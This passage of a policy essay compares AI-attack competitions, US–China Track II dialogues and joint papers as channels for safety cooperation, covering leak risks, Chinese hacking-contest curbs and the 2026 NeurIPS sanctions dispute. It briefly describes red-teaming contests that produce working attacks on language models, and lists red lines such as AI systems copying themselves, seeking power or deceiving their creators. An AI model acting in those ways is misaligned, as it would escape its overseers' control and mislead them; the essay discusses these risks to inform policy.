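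The contest would expose no sensitive information as long as the host trained the models on ordinary rented computers. A tool for a real data centre might have to deal with secret chip designs and security systems. Bucknall and colleagues write that some proposals for hardware verification would work independently of the chip's specifications and could avoid part of this problem. A contest on small models can't show that these proposals would work at full scale.

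Open code, prizes and planted flaws would make it harder to hide a backdoor, and the containers would protect the host from malicious programs. The prizes would be aimed at anyone who might find a backdoor, including researchers in the rival country who would enjoy exposing it. They would have little effect on whoever planted it, since the chance to deceive a rival government is worth more than any bounty.

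The competition would produce a tool that both countries had tried hard to break. They would still have to decide which datasets to forbid, which depends on what each thinks the other might build. Nobody would get access to a frontier model through the competition, or learn from it about past accidents or how an experienced inspector notices that something is wrong. To use the tool to check the other country, each government would also need permission to run it in the other's data centres.

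## What can leak through a competition, and who can shut it down?

Contests to attack AI models are riskier than a contest to break a verification tool because they produce a collection of working attacks. An official in Washington might object that such a contest pays talented people to find weaknesses, ranks the results, and gives them to a rival.

### The security objection

Untested attacks are of little use to someone who wants to misuse a model, but a contest tests them, shows which ones work on several models, and often requires the winners to publish their code. A contest can also show a rival which weaknesses matter. Leading American developers helped design the scenarios for the later Gray Swan contest, so those scenarios are a fair guide to the failures that worry them.

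Some entrants may work for the rival's armed forces. A team from the Army Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army came fifth in the 2021 contest on ImageNet pictures. Chinese organisers ran that contest, but any organiser who admits everyone will admit teams like this one and give them practice as well as information.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research institute, explains how help with safety can become help with capabilities. Developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom and equality. Research into what happens inside models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who can't buy the best chips. And a developer can take a test of whether a model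 helps with cyberattacks and use it to train a model to carry them out. This last example applies directly to contests, because many of them supply the task and the automatic scoring that training by trial and error needs.

Even a purely defensive result could backfire. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials similarly feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks. By the same reasoning, a Chinese army that trusted its AI agents more would give them more to do. But this objection applies to any effort to make a rival's AI safer, and RAND doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The United States also gains when a Chinese model becomes harder for criminals to misuse.

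RAND does favour some contact now, because experts who have never met may be unable to cooperate later. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects like risk management and incident reporting. A contest in attacking models is highly technical, so it would not fit that approach.

### How far openness answers the objection

Defenders of contests can reply that anyone can read what the organiser publishes. American readers, for example, could also learn the Army Engineering University's method from the report on the 2021 contest. Publishing an attack also makes it less useful for spying, because developers can repair the models it works on. This helps companies that want safer products more than agencies that wanted to keep the attack to themselves.

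RAND argues that a lead of just a few months could matter, even if Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of what Americans know. That is a good reason not to hand over a laboratory's private knowledge, but a weaker reason to avoid contests, because the results organisers publish are often new to both countries.

Equal access doesn't guarantee equal benefit, though, because one side may be able to use a result faster. Suppose that attackers need $u$ days to make use of a published attack, and that whoever runs the target needs $f$ days to fix it. The target is then open to attack for

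$$E=\max(0,\ f-u)$$

days. In this invented example, attackers need 5 days. A company that runs a closed model installs a new filter in 12 days, so its users are at risk for 7. The developer of an open-weight model also releases a repaired version in 12 days, but a hospital goes on using its old copy for 200 and is at risk for 195. If the organiser warns both developers 30 days before publishing, the company's users are never at risk, but the hospital still is, for 165 days. At present this would hurt Chinese developers more, because more of their leading models are open. Speed can also favour the United States in another way, since a developer with more advanced chips can train sooner on the published attacks.

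The reply also fails when one side holds back its discoveries. Suppose each country knows 10 attacks that the other doesn't. If American teams publish six of theirs and Chinese teams publish one, the Chinese side now knows 16 attacks and the American side 11, even though everyone could read all seven. Both sides do hold back. Gray Swan's organisers kept most of their successful attacks from the public, and China has told its hackers since 2018 to keep some discoveries within the country.

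### How China withdrew from overseas hacking contests

At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that met in Vancouver in March 2018, teams win money for demonstrating previously unknown flaws in ordinary software and devices. One of its organisers told Insurance Journal (2025) that Chinese companies had won the top title at every event from 2016, when the title began, until they stopped taking part.

In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, argued publicly that security flaws discovered by Chinese experts should stay in China. At the end of that year, the government told another security company, Beijing Chaitin Technology, not to enter global hacking contests, according to a company representative in the South China Morning Post's *China discourages its cybersecurity experts from global hacking competitions*. Shortly before the March 2018 Pwn2Own hacking contest, the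 head of the team that runs it confirmed that regulations in some countries "no longer allow participation", according to CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*.

A written notice followed on 5 June 2018. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*. It bars entrants in overseas contests from giving foreigners information about vulnerabilities that could endanger China's national security or public interest. People who work on major state or military cybersecurity projects must report to the police if they enter. CSET's introduction says they need police approval, but the translated clause requires only a report, and the notice does not ban travel. The absence from Pwn2Own was therefore probably due more to private instructions like the one to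 Chaitin than to the notice.

The notice also covers contests inside China. Anyone who discovers a dangerous flaw at such a contest should promptly tell the police as well as the product's maker, and organisers must not use high-value prizes to attract entrants.

China started its own version of Pwn2Own, the Tianfu Cup, in 2018. At least one foreign company took part early on. STAR Labs, a Singaporean firm, announced in *Tianfu Cup 2019* (2019) that one of its researchers had broken into Adobe's PDF reader there. In 2021, entrants earned $1.9 million for attacks on products including Windows, Chrome and Apple's iOS. The contest then disappeared for 2024 and 2025. *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* reports that it returned on 29 and 30 January 2026, apparently under the Ministry of Public Security. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with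 Government Control and Secrecy*, a less reliable account, adds that the organisers blocked foreign visitors from the website, cut the prize pool to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and published no results.

Chinese hackers kept competing, but foreigners learned much less from them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted 45 to 56 hacking contests a year in China over three years. The police, the Ministry of State Security and the army support this contest system. Chinese military teams can therefore get plenty of practice without entering a foreign contest, which weakens one part of the security objection.

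In 2021 China introduced a rule on reporting software vulnerabilities. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Most Dangerous Precedent*, people in China who find a previously unknown flaw must tell the government, and may not tell anyone abroad except the product's manufacturer. The institute relied on the Associated Press for its account of the rule, so it is somewhat uncertain whether individual finders have a duty to report. But if the limit on telling foreigners is as strict as the institute describes, a Chinese entrant can't legally show such a flaw to a foreign contest organiser.

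It is unclear whether tricking a language model counts as finding a vulnerability in a "network product", the rule's term. A flaw in an AI agent's web browser probably would. In a contest like Gray Swan's, every message passes through the organiser's website, so a Chinese entrant would disclose such an attack to a foreign organisation just by trying it.

So far these rules have left room for AI contests. Tsinghua's team attacked image classifiers in Las Vegas two months after the notice of June 2018, and Tsinghua and Alibaba invited foreigners to their own contests in 2021. Some exchange also continues in *capture-the-flag* contests, where teams usually look for flaws that the organiser has planted in software made for the event. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Making History!* lists the DEF CON contest among its student team's successes. According to CTFtime, a Chinese team's online contest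 in January 2026 was open to entrants anywhere and offered the winner a place in the finals of a Chinese league. Pwn2Own's organisers had said that the new rules affected capture-the-flag contests too, so China seems to apply its curbs unevenly. An organiser who wants Chinese entrants probably has a better chance with an invented company's software than with a product on sale, though the results will be less useful to people who run commercial software.

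### American lists, and the NeurIPS dispute

The United States restricts dealings with foreign organisations through several lists. The strictest is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans generally may not do business at all. The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what Americans may export to the organisations on it. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* notes that these limits on business include no rules about academic publishing or attending conferences. The export regulations also generally exclude published information, including work that researchers submit for open publication. A Chinese team can therefore read the winning code on a public website, but the exemption doesn't cover private technical advice or a loan of advanced chips.

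Prize money is harder to send across the border than code. An American organiser can't lawfully pay anyone on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals without a licence. Under the general law on prize competitions run by federal agencies, only American citizens, permanent residents and companies based in the United States can receive prizes, so a Chinese team could rank first and still get no money.

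In 2026 NeurIPS, the conference that hosted the 2017 contest, went further than the law required. It belongs to a foundation in California. Its handbook for that year's authors, released on 23 March, had a clause barring SDNs and anyone affiliated with them, as quoted in Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. But the handbook also linked to a government search tool that covers many more organisations. This effectively barred companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*.

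Journalists disagreed about who was on which list. UDN's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議* relayed a report that Huawei and SMIC were SDNs. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters reporter Baptista's account that the new rule had widened an earlier ban covering only SDNs.

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by urging researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The next day, the Chinese Association of Automation announced that it would remove NeurIPS from its own list. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped accepting applications for funding to travel to the conference. CAST also said in its *Statement* (2026) that NeurIPS papers accepted that year would not count as representative work in applications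 for its projects.

NeurIPS apologised later that day, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and replaced the link (NeurIPS, 2026). The ban is now narrower. Under NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference still rejects work from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes is affiliated with one, because it considers peer review a prohibited service. The law may be less strict, since the Treasury clarified in 2004 that ordinary peer review is permissible, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). But the clarification may not cover every kind of sanction, and a conference has little reason to risk a penalty by testing it.

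CAST kept its measures but softened them. It said that it would not interfere with anyone's submissions, that a 2026 paper could still count if a national scientific society approved it, and that it would decide about 2027 later, as UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reported. Even so, a Chinese scientist told The Wire China in April (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that many colleagues would not submit papers that year because they feared that others would think it "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer.

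The dispute matters for contests because NeurIPS applies the main handbook's general policies to its competition track. The sanctions clause therefore presumably covers people who propose a contest, but it is less clear whether it covers those who only enter one. The track continued after the dispute, and NeurIPS (2026) announced 16 competitions in July. By December, according to the headline of NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), Liu Tie-Yan had become the first invited speaker from a Chinese university or research institute. Relations with the conference had evidently not collapsed, though one invitation is little evidence of how many Chinese teams entered its contests.

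Nobody has reported that either government ordered the ban or the boycott. A wrong link was enough to bar some Chinese entrants, and professional bodies that control funding and recognition could discourage many others.

### What survives a political break

Published code and data last longest, because nobody can recall files that people in both countries have already copied. The 2018 entrants could have built on the 2017 teams' code even if the organisers had fallen out. NeurIPS currently requires contest data to be freely available and tells reviewers that a contest should produce "lasting community resources, not just a leaderboard".

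Travel is much easier to stop. NeurIPS holds its competition workshops in person, but the United States restricts visas for some Chinese researchers with ties to military-linked institutions. China can bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they break its export controls and threaten its industrial or technological security, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Chinese researchers submitted the most papers to IJCAI, another major AI conference, in 2026 even though the China Computer Federation had downgraded it, but visa problems kept many of them from attending, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. A contest could still continue online, but entrants would lose the workshops and live rounds where they might get to know each other.

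Prizes stop when a sponsor withdraws or a winner's employer is put on a government's restricted list. A government order can cut off live access to a company's model the same day, as the American order of June 2026 did. Whoever holds the hidden test set keeps it, so researchers on the other side can keep improving the old code but can't get a new score that their rivals would believe.

Old attacks also lose value as models change. An organiser who expects politics to interrupt the contest could therefore publish the code, data and scoring program after every round, once developers have had time to make repairs, instead of waiting for the final. If the contest then stopped halfway, both communities would at least have the results of the earlier rounds and a way to score new work on the published tasks.

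## How do Track II dialogues compare with competitions?

Track II dialogues commonly cover subjects that competitions leave out, such as each side's fears, intentions and past accidents. Participants don't have to score the answers, but they also can't check them by running a program.

### How a dialogue works

In a typical Track II dialogue, an institution in each country picks a team, and the teams meet for a few days somewhere neutral. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) collected advice for organisers from comparable past events and research on Track II diplomacy. They recommend inviting people who will engage constructively, and suggest a Chatham House rule, under which participants may share what they heard but not who said it. Organisers can keep part of the guest list secret, and can split the meeting into working groups if it gets stuck.

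After a dialogue, the organisers may publish a readout that attributes no remarks to anyone, or a joint text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing. Participants may also brief officials, who can use an idea or ignore it. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in such talks, says that governments keep "total deniability". Two professors can therefore explore a compromise that neither government could yet risk proposing.

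Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. Two of the best known work very differently.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded it. More than 40 people attended the 14th round in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026). They discussed how humans might lose control of AI systems and how terrorists and other non-state groups might misuse them.

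Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) transcribes a public event where participants described their methods. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said the organisers published nothing about it for the first few years. Before the early meetings, each team sent the other memos, including one on how AI systems fail. He thought the memos were among the most useful things they did. A government that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers expects the rival to rush, and so has a reason to cut corners itself. A competent memo weakens that reason by showing that the other side does understand them.

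The two sides also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and took care that nobody could tell which country it belonged to. Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices showed what it feared most. The games were much closer to joint threat modelling than anything in a contest, and they did not require participants to describe real infrastructure such as a power grid.

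The dialogue's main published product is a glossary. Each team wrote its own definitions so that readers could compare them, although the glossary is often described as joint. The American team published its definitions on 30 August 2024 as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An existential risk is defined the same way, but for the whole world. A Chinese reader can therefore learn that the American team would call an event "existential" even if most of humanity was unharmed.

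Such differences can undermine an agreement. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting China's own technology from foreign threats, whereas an American might think of protecting users. The glossaries can't reconcile the two sides' aims, but they make it harder to sign a text without noticing that those aims differ.

Edelman says the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". This seems right about the governments but less accurate about the people in the room. Meserole described "a really high trust environment", and Xiao Qian of CISS said the experts had built trust as they had hoped to. This took time, and Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions from 2019 to 2024 "progressed haltingly".

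Participants in a dialogue must trust each other to speak honestly and to be discreet about what they hear, so a dialogue is not strictly a low-trust channel. However, the two governments do not need to trust each other before their experts can meet.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, mostly to agree on public statements. IDAIS had met five times by 2026: at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, and then in Venice, Shanghai and London, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in the site's essay contest that year.

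The Beijing meeting produced the best-known statement. Its 24 signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao), as well as the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Some British government officials also signed, so the meeting wasn't purely unofficial. The statement set five red lines for AI systems:

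- copying or improving themselves without human approval
- seeking power
- helping people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own
- deceiving their creators.

Agreeing on a red line is easier than telling whether a system has crossed it. The scientists turned to enforcement in Venice, and their statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says that developers must show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. It also suggests that countries could make market access depend on meeting global standards. A contest organiser could help test some of this, for instance by measuring how often a model deceives its users, but someone would first need to decide that deception is a red line.

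### What can participants safely discuss?

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, advise participants on how to avoid leaking sensitive information. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that also published the advice for organisers. They worry about two kinds of leak: *proliferation*, which spreads knowledge of how to build AI systems with dangerous abilities, and *unintended capabilities disclosure*, which reveals how advanced a country's systems are when its government would rather keep that private.

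Guest and Williams's remedy is mainly to stick to public information. Participants can compare how developers organise red teaming and outside audits, and how each country regulates AI. They can discuss where to set red lines, how to keep dangerous models away from third parties and, using published research, how a catastrophe might happen. Guest and Williams also think it fairly safe to share technical methods that do little to make a model more useful, such as ways to detect abnormal behaviour or to keep AI systems safe when they interact with one another.

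Even a discussion of good practice can reveal sensitive information. If a participant mentions that a developer has begun red teaming for a particular danger, others may infer that its models now pose that danger. If one team talks mostly about cyberattacks, the other may conclude that the first has seen alarming results there. Either inference could be wrong, and a wrong guess about a rival's capabilities can also do harm.

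*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a study from the University of Oxford, similarly leaves national security matters, including tests for dangerous capabilities, to governments and recommends that Track II dialogues discuss new approaches to safety. Guest, Aird and Heide would also avoid military applications, because the topic encourages participants to think about winning. But the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have discussed almost nothing but military applications for most of their history, so this advice probably matters more for a meeting of computer scientists than for one that includes retired officers.

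### Contests and dialogues compared

| | Open competition | Track II dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Attacks, defences and scores | Fears, intentions, past incidents and the meaning of terms |
| Who can take part | Anyone eligible | Invited experts |
| Access to models | Whatever the organiser supplies | Usually none |
| How others check a claim | Run the code on hidden material | Ask more questions, or compare it with public documents |
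| People reached directly | From 63 in one track in 2018 to almost 2,000 in 2025 | 24 signatories in Beijing; about 30 to 40 people at recent Brookings–Tsinghua rounds |
| Route to governments | Published results, and any public institute that sponsors or judges | Former officials, briefings and public statements |

The largest difference is how much each should change a listener's beliefs. Suppose an expert from either country says its laboratories test every model for dangerous abilities before release. If this is true, the expert will certainly say so. If it is false, the expert might still say so nine times out of ten, out of loyalty or ignorance. By the formula used earlier for contest records, the statement multiplies the odds that it is true by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. In the earlier example, a single top-three finish multiplied the odds that a team was strong by 10.

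Some statements in Track II dialogues are stronger evidence than others. It is hard to describe accurately how AI systems fail without understanding them, so the early memos were evidence of competence, though not of good intentions. Admissions are also more believable than reassurances, because a developer that wanted to look safe would have little reason to invent a story about its own agents breaking into a hospital's network. But the advice to stick to public information discourages many of the most useful admissions.

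Promises are even harder to check. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese participants, said at the Brookings event that governments had spent years on norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but couldn't verify who was keeping to them and ended up accusing each other. He thought AI safety might go better because it is more technical. Kimmel cites the 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal commercial secrets through hacking for competitive advantage. The agreement depended on intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge that.

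Dialogues are much better than contests at creating lasting contacts. Many of the same people have met repeatedly over seven years, and Meserole thought the dinners and side conversations were "incredibly powerful". When the pandemic forced the talks online, the participants already knew one another. By contrast, strong teams learned of each other through the image-recognition contests of 2017 and 2018, but little visible joint research followed. Unlike dialogues, however, contests are open to unknown students.

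### Who is in the room?

One criticism of dialogues is that they gather people who already agree. This is partly deliberate, since organisers look for constructive participants. The same names also recur. Andrew Yao, for example, signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

Kimmel asked two groups to rate the value of 12 possible topics for official talks and the chance of meaningful progress on each. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and the other was six people involved in Track II or AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

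A sample of thirteen people, drawn largely from one man's professional contacts, is weak evidence. The officials may also have been too pessimistic after years of failed talks. Still, the result is what we would expect if the criticism were right. A statement that optimists in both countries can sign is weak evidence of what the sceptics in either government would accept.

The dialogue participants disagree about important facts. Ryan Hass of Brookings noticed that his Chinese colleagues were more doubtful about when, or whether, AI would match human abilities in general. Dong Ting of CISS attributed this partly to different philosophical traditions and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical products. But the participants all believe that talking is worthwhile. A competition doesn't require that belief, because someone who thinks all cooperation with the rival is foolish can still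 enter to win.

A second criticism is that the Chinese participants may speak for the state. Guest, Aird and Heide expect them to have closer government connections than the Americans on average, and think this may limit what they can say. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped host IDAIS in 2024, gets money from the central and city governments. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels on its team and says that "a few important team members" prefer to remain anonymous. The American side also includes former officials, among them its leader, Colin Kahl, who was President Biden's under secretary of defense for policy.

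How much a Track II participant's official ties matter depends on what the listener wants to know. Someone who repeats the official view is a good source on what the Chinese government wants foreigners to hear, but not on what Chinese scientists privately believe. People with close official ties are also more likely to pass an American idea to someone who can act on it. In a competition, an entrant's loyalties don't affect whether their attack works.

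### Has any dialogue changed policy?

The most promising case is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Seven months earlier, Hass and Kahl wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the experts in their dialogue already had a common understanding on this point. Kahl later said they were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle.

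Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, went further and said the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is hard to believe, because the experts had reached their understanding by April 2024 and the American glossary did not appear until the end of August.

The more modest claim, that the experts' discussions helped, is plausible because the experts reached the idea first and people on both sides knew officials. But the governments also had their own channels. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) introduces the leaders' affirmations on AI by crediting a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and the countries' support for each other's resolutions at the United Nations. Kimmel mentions an official working group on nuclear command and control in the same year. Showing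 that the experts made the difference would require a draft that officials had copied, or an official's account of where the idea came from. Such evidence is rare because Track II dialogues are deniable, which makes them attractive to governments.

The limits of that influence are better documented. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years when the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. China-US Focus credits dialogues like theirs with laying "an important foundation" for talks between the governments. Yet Hass himself calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation for the two sides' mismatched aims. The experts either had not warned their governments about the mismatch or had been ignored.

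Ideas from these dialogues may also reach government more easily in Beijing than in Washington. The China Focus essay argues that the Americans who take part mostly move in different professional circles from those who brief Congress, and that no process brings the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. Chinese institutions are closer to the state. If this is right, an American who explains a safety practice at a dialogue has a better chance of influencing Chinese policy than a Chinese participant has of influencing American policy.

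A more recent sequence fits that pattern. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams met in Dubai in November 2025 to work on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. In June 2026, Sun Chenghao of CISS called for a framework of this kind that many countries could accept, in a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In October, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian suggested a common scale of AI risks for the next official talks. The officials may have got the idea from the experts, but the order of events would be the same if Chinese officials had wanted the scale all along and had let the experts try it out on the Americans first.

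## How do joint papers compare with competitions?

A joint paper can be the work of a few researchers from both countries who spend months on an experiment and write up the result. It can also be a text about AI safety whose editors list a hundred commenters as contributors. By the definitions of Bucknall and colleagues, the small team is collaborating, while the large group is mostly coordinating, because its members state a common view and then go back to their own work.

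### How often researchers in the two countries write together

In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it stayed first in every later year that Bucknall and colleagues counted. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

China's lead partly reflects how much safety research it produces. ETO, a research group that tracks scientific publications, found 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation, 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one and 2,471 with an author at a British one. If Americans picked foreign partners at random from everyone in the field, they would write with Chinese colleagues about 2.7 times as often as with British ones. These totals are rough. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains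 that a machine learning model picks out the articles using a very broad definition of safety and sometimes makes mistakes, and that the data leave out work published only in Chinese.

In research on bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 29 joint papers between the United States and the United Kingdom, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China. The 13 papers with China are about 3% of the 389 that had an American author.

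The newest figures cover AI as a whole. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* reports a journalist's search of the papers presented at NeurIPS in December 2025, which found that 141 of 5,290 had authors at institutions in both countries. A year earlier, 134 of 4,497 did, so the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

These papers predate the NeurIPS dispute of March 2026, and any damage to partnerships may take a while to show. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out that co-authorship reflects government policy only indirectly and after a publication lag.

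Researchers in the US and China draw on each other's methods more often than they write papers together. WIRED found that the transformer, a model design that Google researchers invented, appeared in 292 of the 2025 papers with authors at Chinese institutions. Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with authors at American institutions.

A simple count of joint papers also treats the 2017 contest report, whose 23 authors mostly worked apart, like an experiment by three close colleagues. One remedy is to give each pair of co-authors a weight of

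$$w=\frac{1}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of authors. The link between the two authors of a two-person paper then counts as 1, while a link between a Tsinghua student and a Google researcher on the contest report counts as 1/22.

### What a small team has to share

A small team of this kind, with two researchers at Peking University and one in North America, won the 2021 contest on ImageNet pictures. They were attacking image classifiers, so neither side had to reveal anything about its country's infrastructure or an unreleased frontier model.

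A project on language models can require more trust. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory in Pittsburgh and one in Beijing want to know whether chatbots that refuse dangerous requests in English also refuse them in Chinese. The American team writes the requests, and the Chinese team rewrites them in natural Chinese. Each team tests its own country's models, and the teams exchange the models' answers.

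In a contest, the organiser would run all the tests. In a joint paper, each team has to trust the other's honesty, because it can't see whether its partner sent every request or left out embarrassing answers. Each team also learns which requests get past the other country's safeguards before the developers have fixed them, so each has to trust the other not to leak or misuse them. Either team could take the shared draft and publish first. The teams also have to negotiate author order, whereas a contest's scoring formula settles who gets the credit.

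Co-authors can check some of this themselves. Suppose both teams judge the same 200 answers without seeing each other's verdicts, and agree on 180. They would have agreed on many of these by luck, because most answers are harmless. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the teams agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each team calls 20% of the answers harmful, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A team that invented its verdicts at random would score close to 0. But this check can't show whether a partner passed the requests to someone else.

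Universities and governments add their own checks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, under national guidance academics are typically asked to consider whether someone could misuse the results and whether a partner has military links. They may also have to check sanctions lists for the partner and its institution, and consult the Commerce Control List, which names items under American export controls, such as some encryption software. Those controls can also cover private technical advice, so co-authors have to be careful about what they send each other during the project.

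Bucknall and colleagues see it as a gap that few of these checks take account of the particular technology. A search of the sanctions lists returns the same result for a Beijing laboratory whether the project is about false claims by chatbots or AI-driven cyberattacks, though the cyberattack project could reveal far more.

### What the team gets in return

The 20 answers on which the two teams disagreed may be the most useful part of the project. Perhaps the Chinese judges thought an answer would help an attacker, while the Americans thought any competent attacker would already know it. To settle this, they would have to say what sort of attacker they had in mind, which is the beginning of a joint threat model. Contest entrants never need this conversation, because the organiser has already decided what counts as a success. Co-authors can also change the question halfway through if they find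 they have been measuring the wrong thing.

People who work on the same code for months also pass on tacit knowledge, and a shared laboratory allows this on a larger scale. Microsoft set up a research institute in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which greatly advanced AI research worldwide. The institute's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI developer. An American official might see his career as evidence that cooperation can strengthen a rival's capabilities.

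### Institutions or old friends?

The co-authorship figures count researchers by where they work, so sceptics would be wrong to object that they simply reflect Chinese researchers working abroad. A researcher from Shanghai who works at Berkeley adds to them only if she writes with someone working in China, such as a former classmate in Beijing. NeurIPS's spokesperson, Katherine Gorman, told WIRED that students and advisers often go on collaborating long after the student has left.

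WIRED's program identified "joint" papers by looking for the names of American and Chinese institutions in the authors' details, so a paper written by one visiting student who listed both Tsinghua and Berkeley could have counted. Microsoft's Beijing staff are also hard to classify, because they work in China for an American company.

The objection is probably right that many partnerships grow out of earlier ties, but that doesn't make them less valuable. A former student and adviser already trust each other, so they can share unfinished work that strangers would keep to themselves. However, such pairs form only when people move. If fewer Chinese students trained in the United States, the number of joint papers could hold up for years while existing pairs kept writing, and then fall. A researcher could estimate how much depends on these ties by removing every paper whose American and Chinese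 authors had once worked or studied at the same institution and counting the rest.

### The consensus documents

Singapore organised two meetings on AI safety research. The first, in April 2025, led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). The second, in May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had a third lead writer, Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI in Beijing. Both documents list contributors, who did not speak for their employers, and neither has signatories.

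The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, summarises the evidence on AI's abilities and risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. A panel of experts nominated by governments commented on the draft, but the writers decided what to include.

| | Singapore, 2025 | Singapore, 2026 | International report, 2026 |
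|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries | More than 30 writers; panel members from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Senior group, Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 organisers | 5 of 14 organisers | 2 of 24 senior advisers |
| Senior group, American institutions | 3 of 8 organisers | 4 of 14 organisers | At least 9 of 24 senior advisers |
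| Chinese AI companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI | None among the reviewers |
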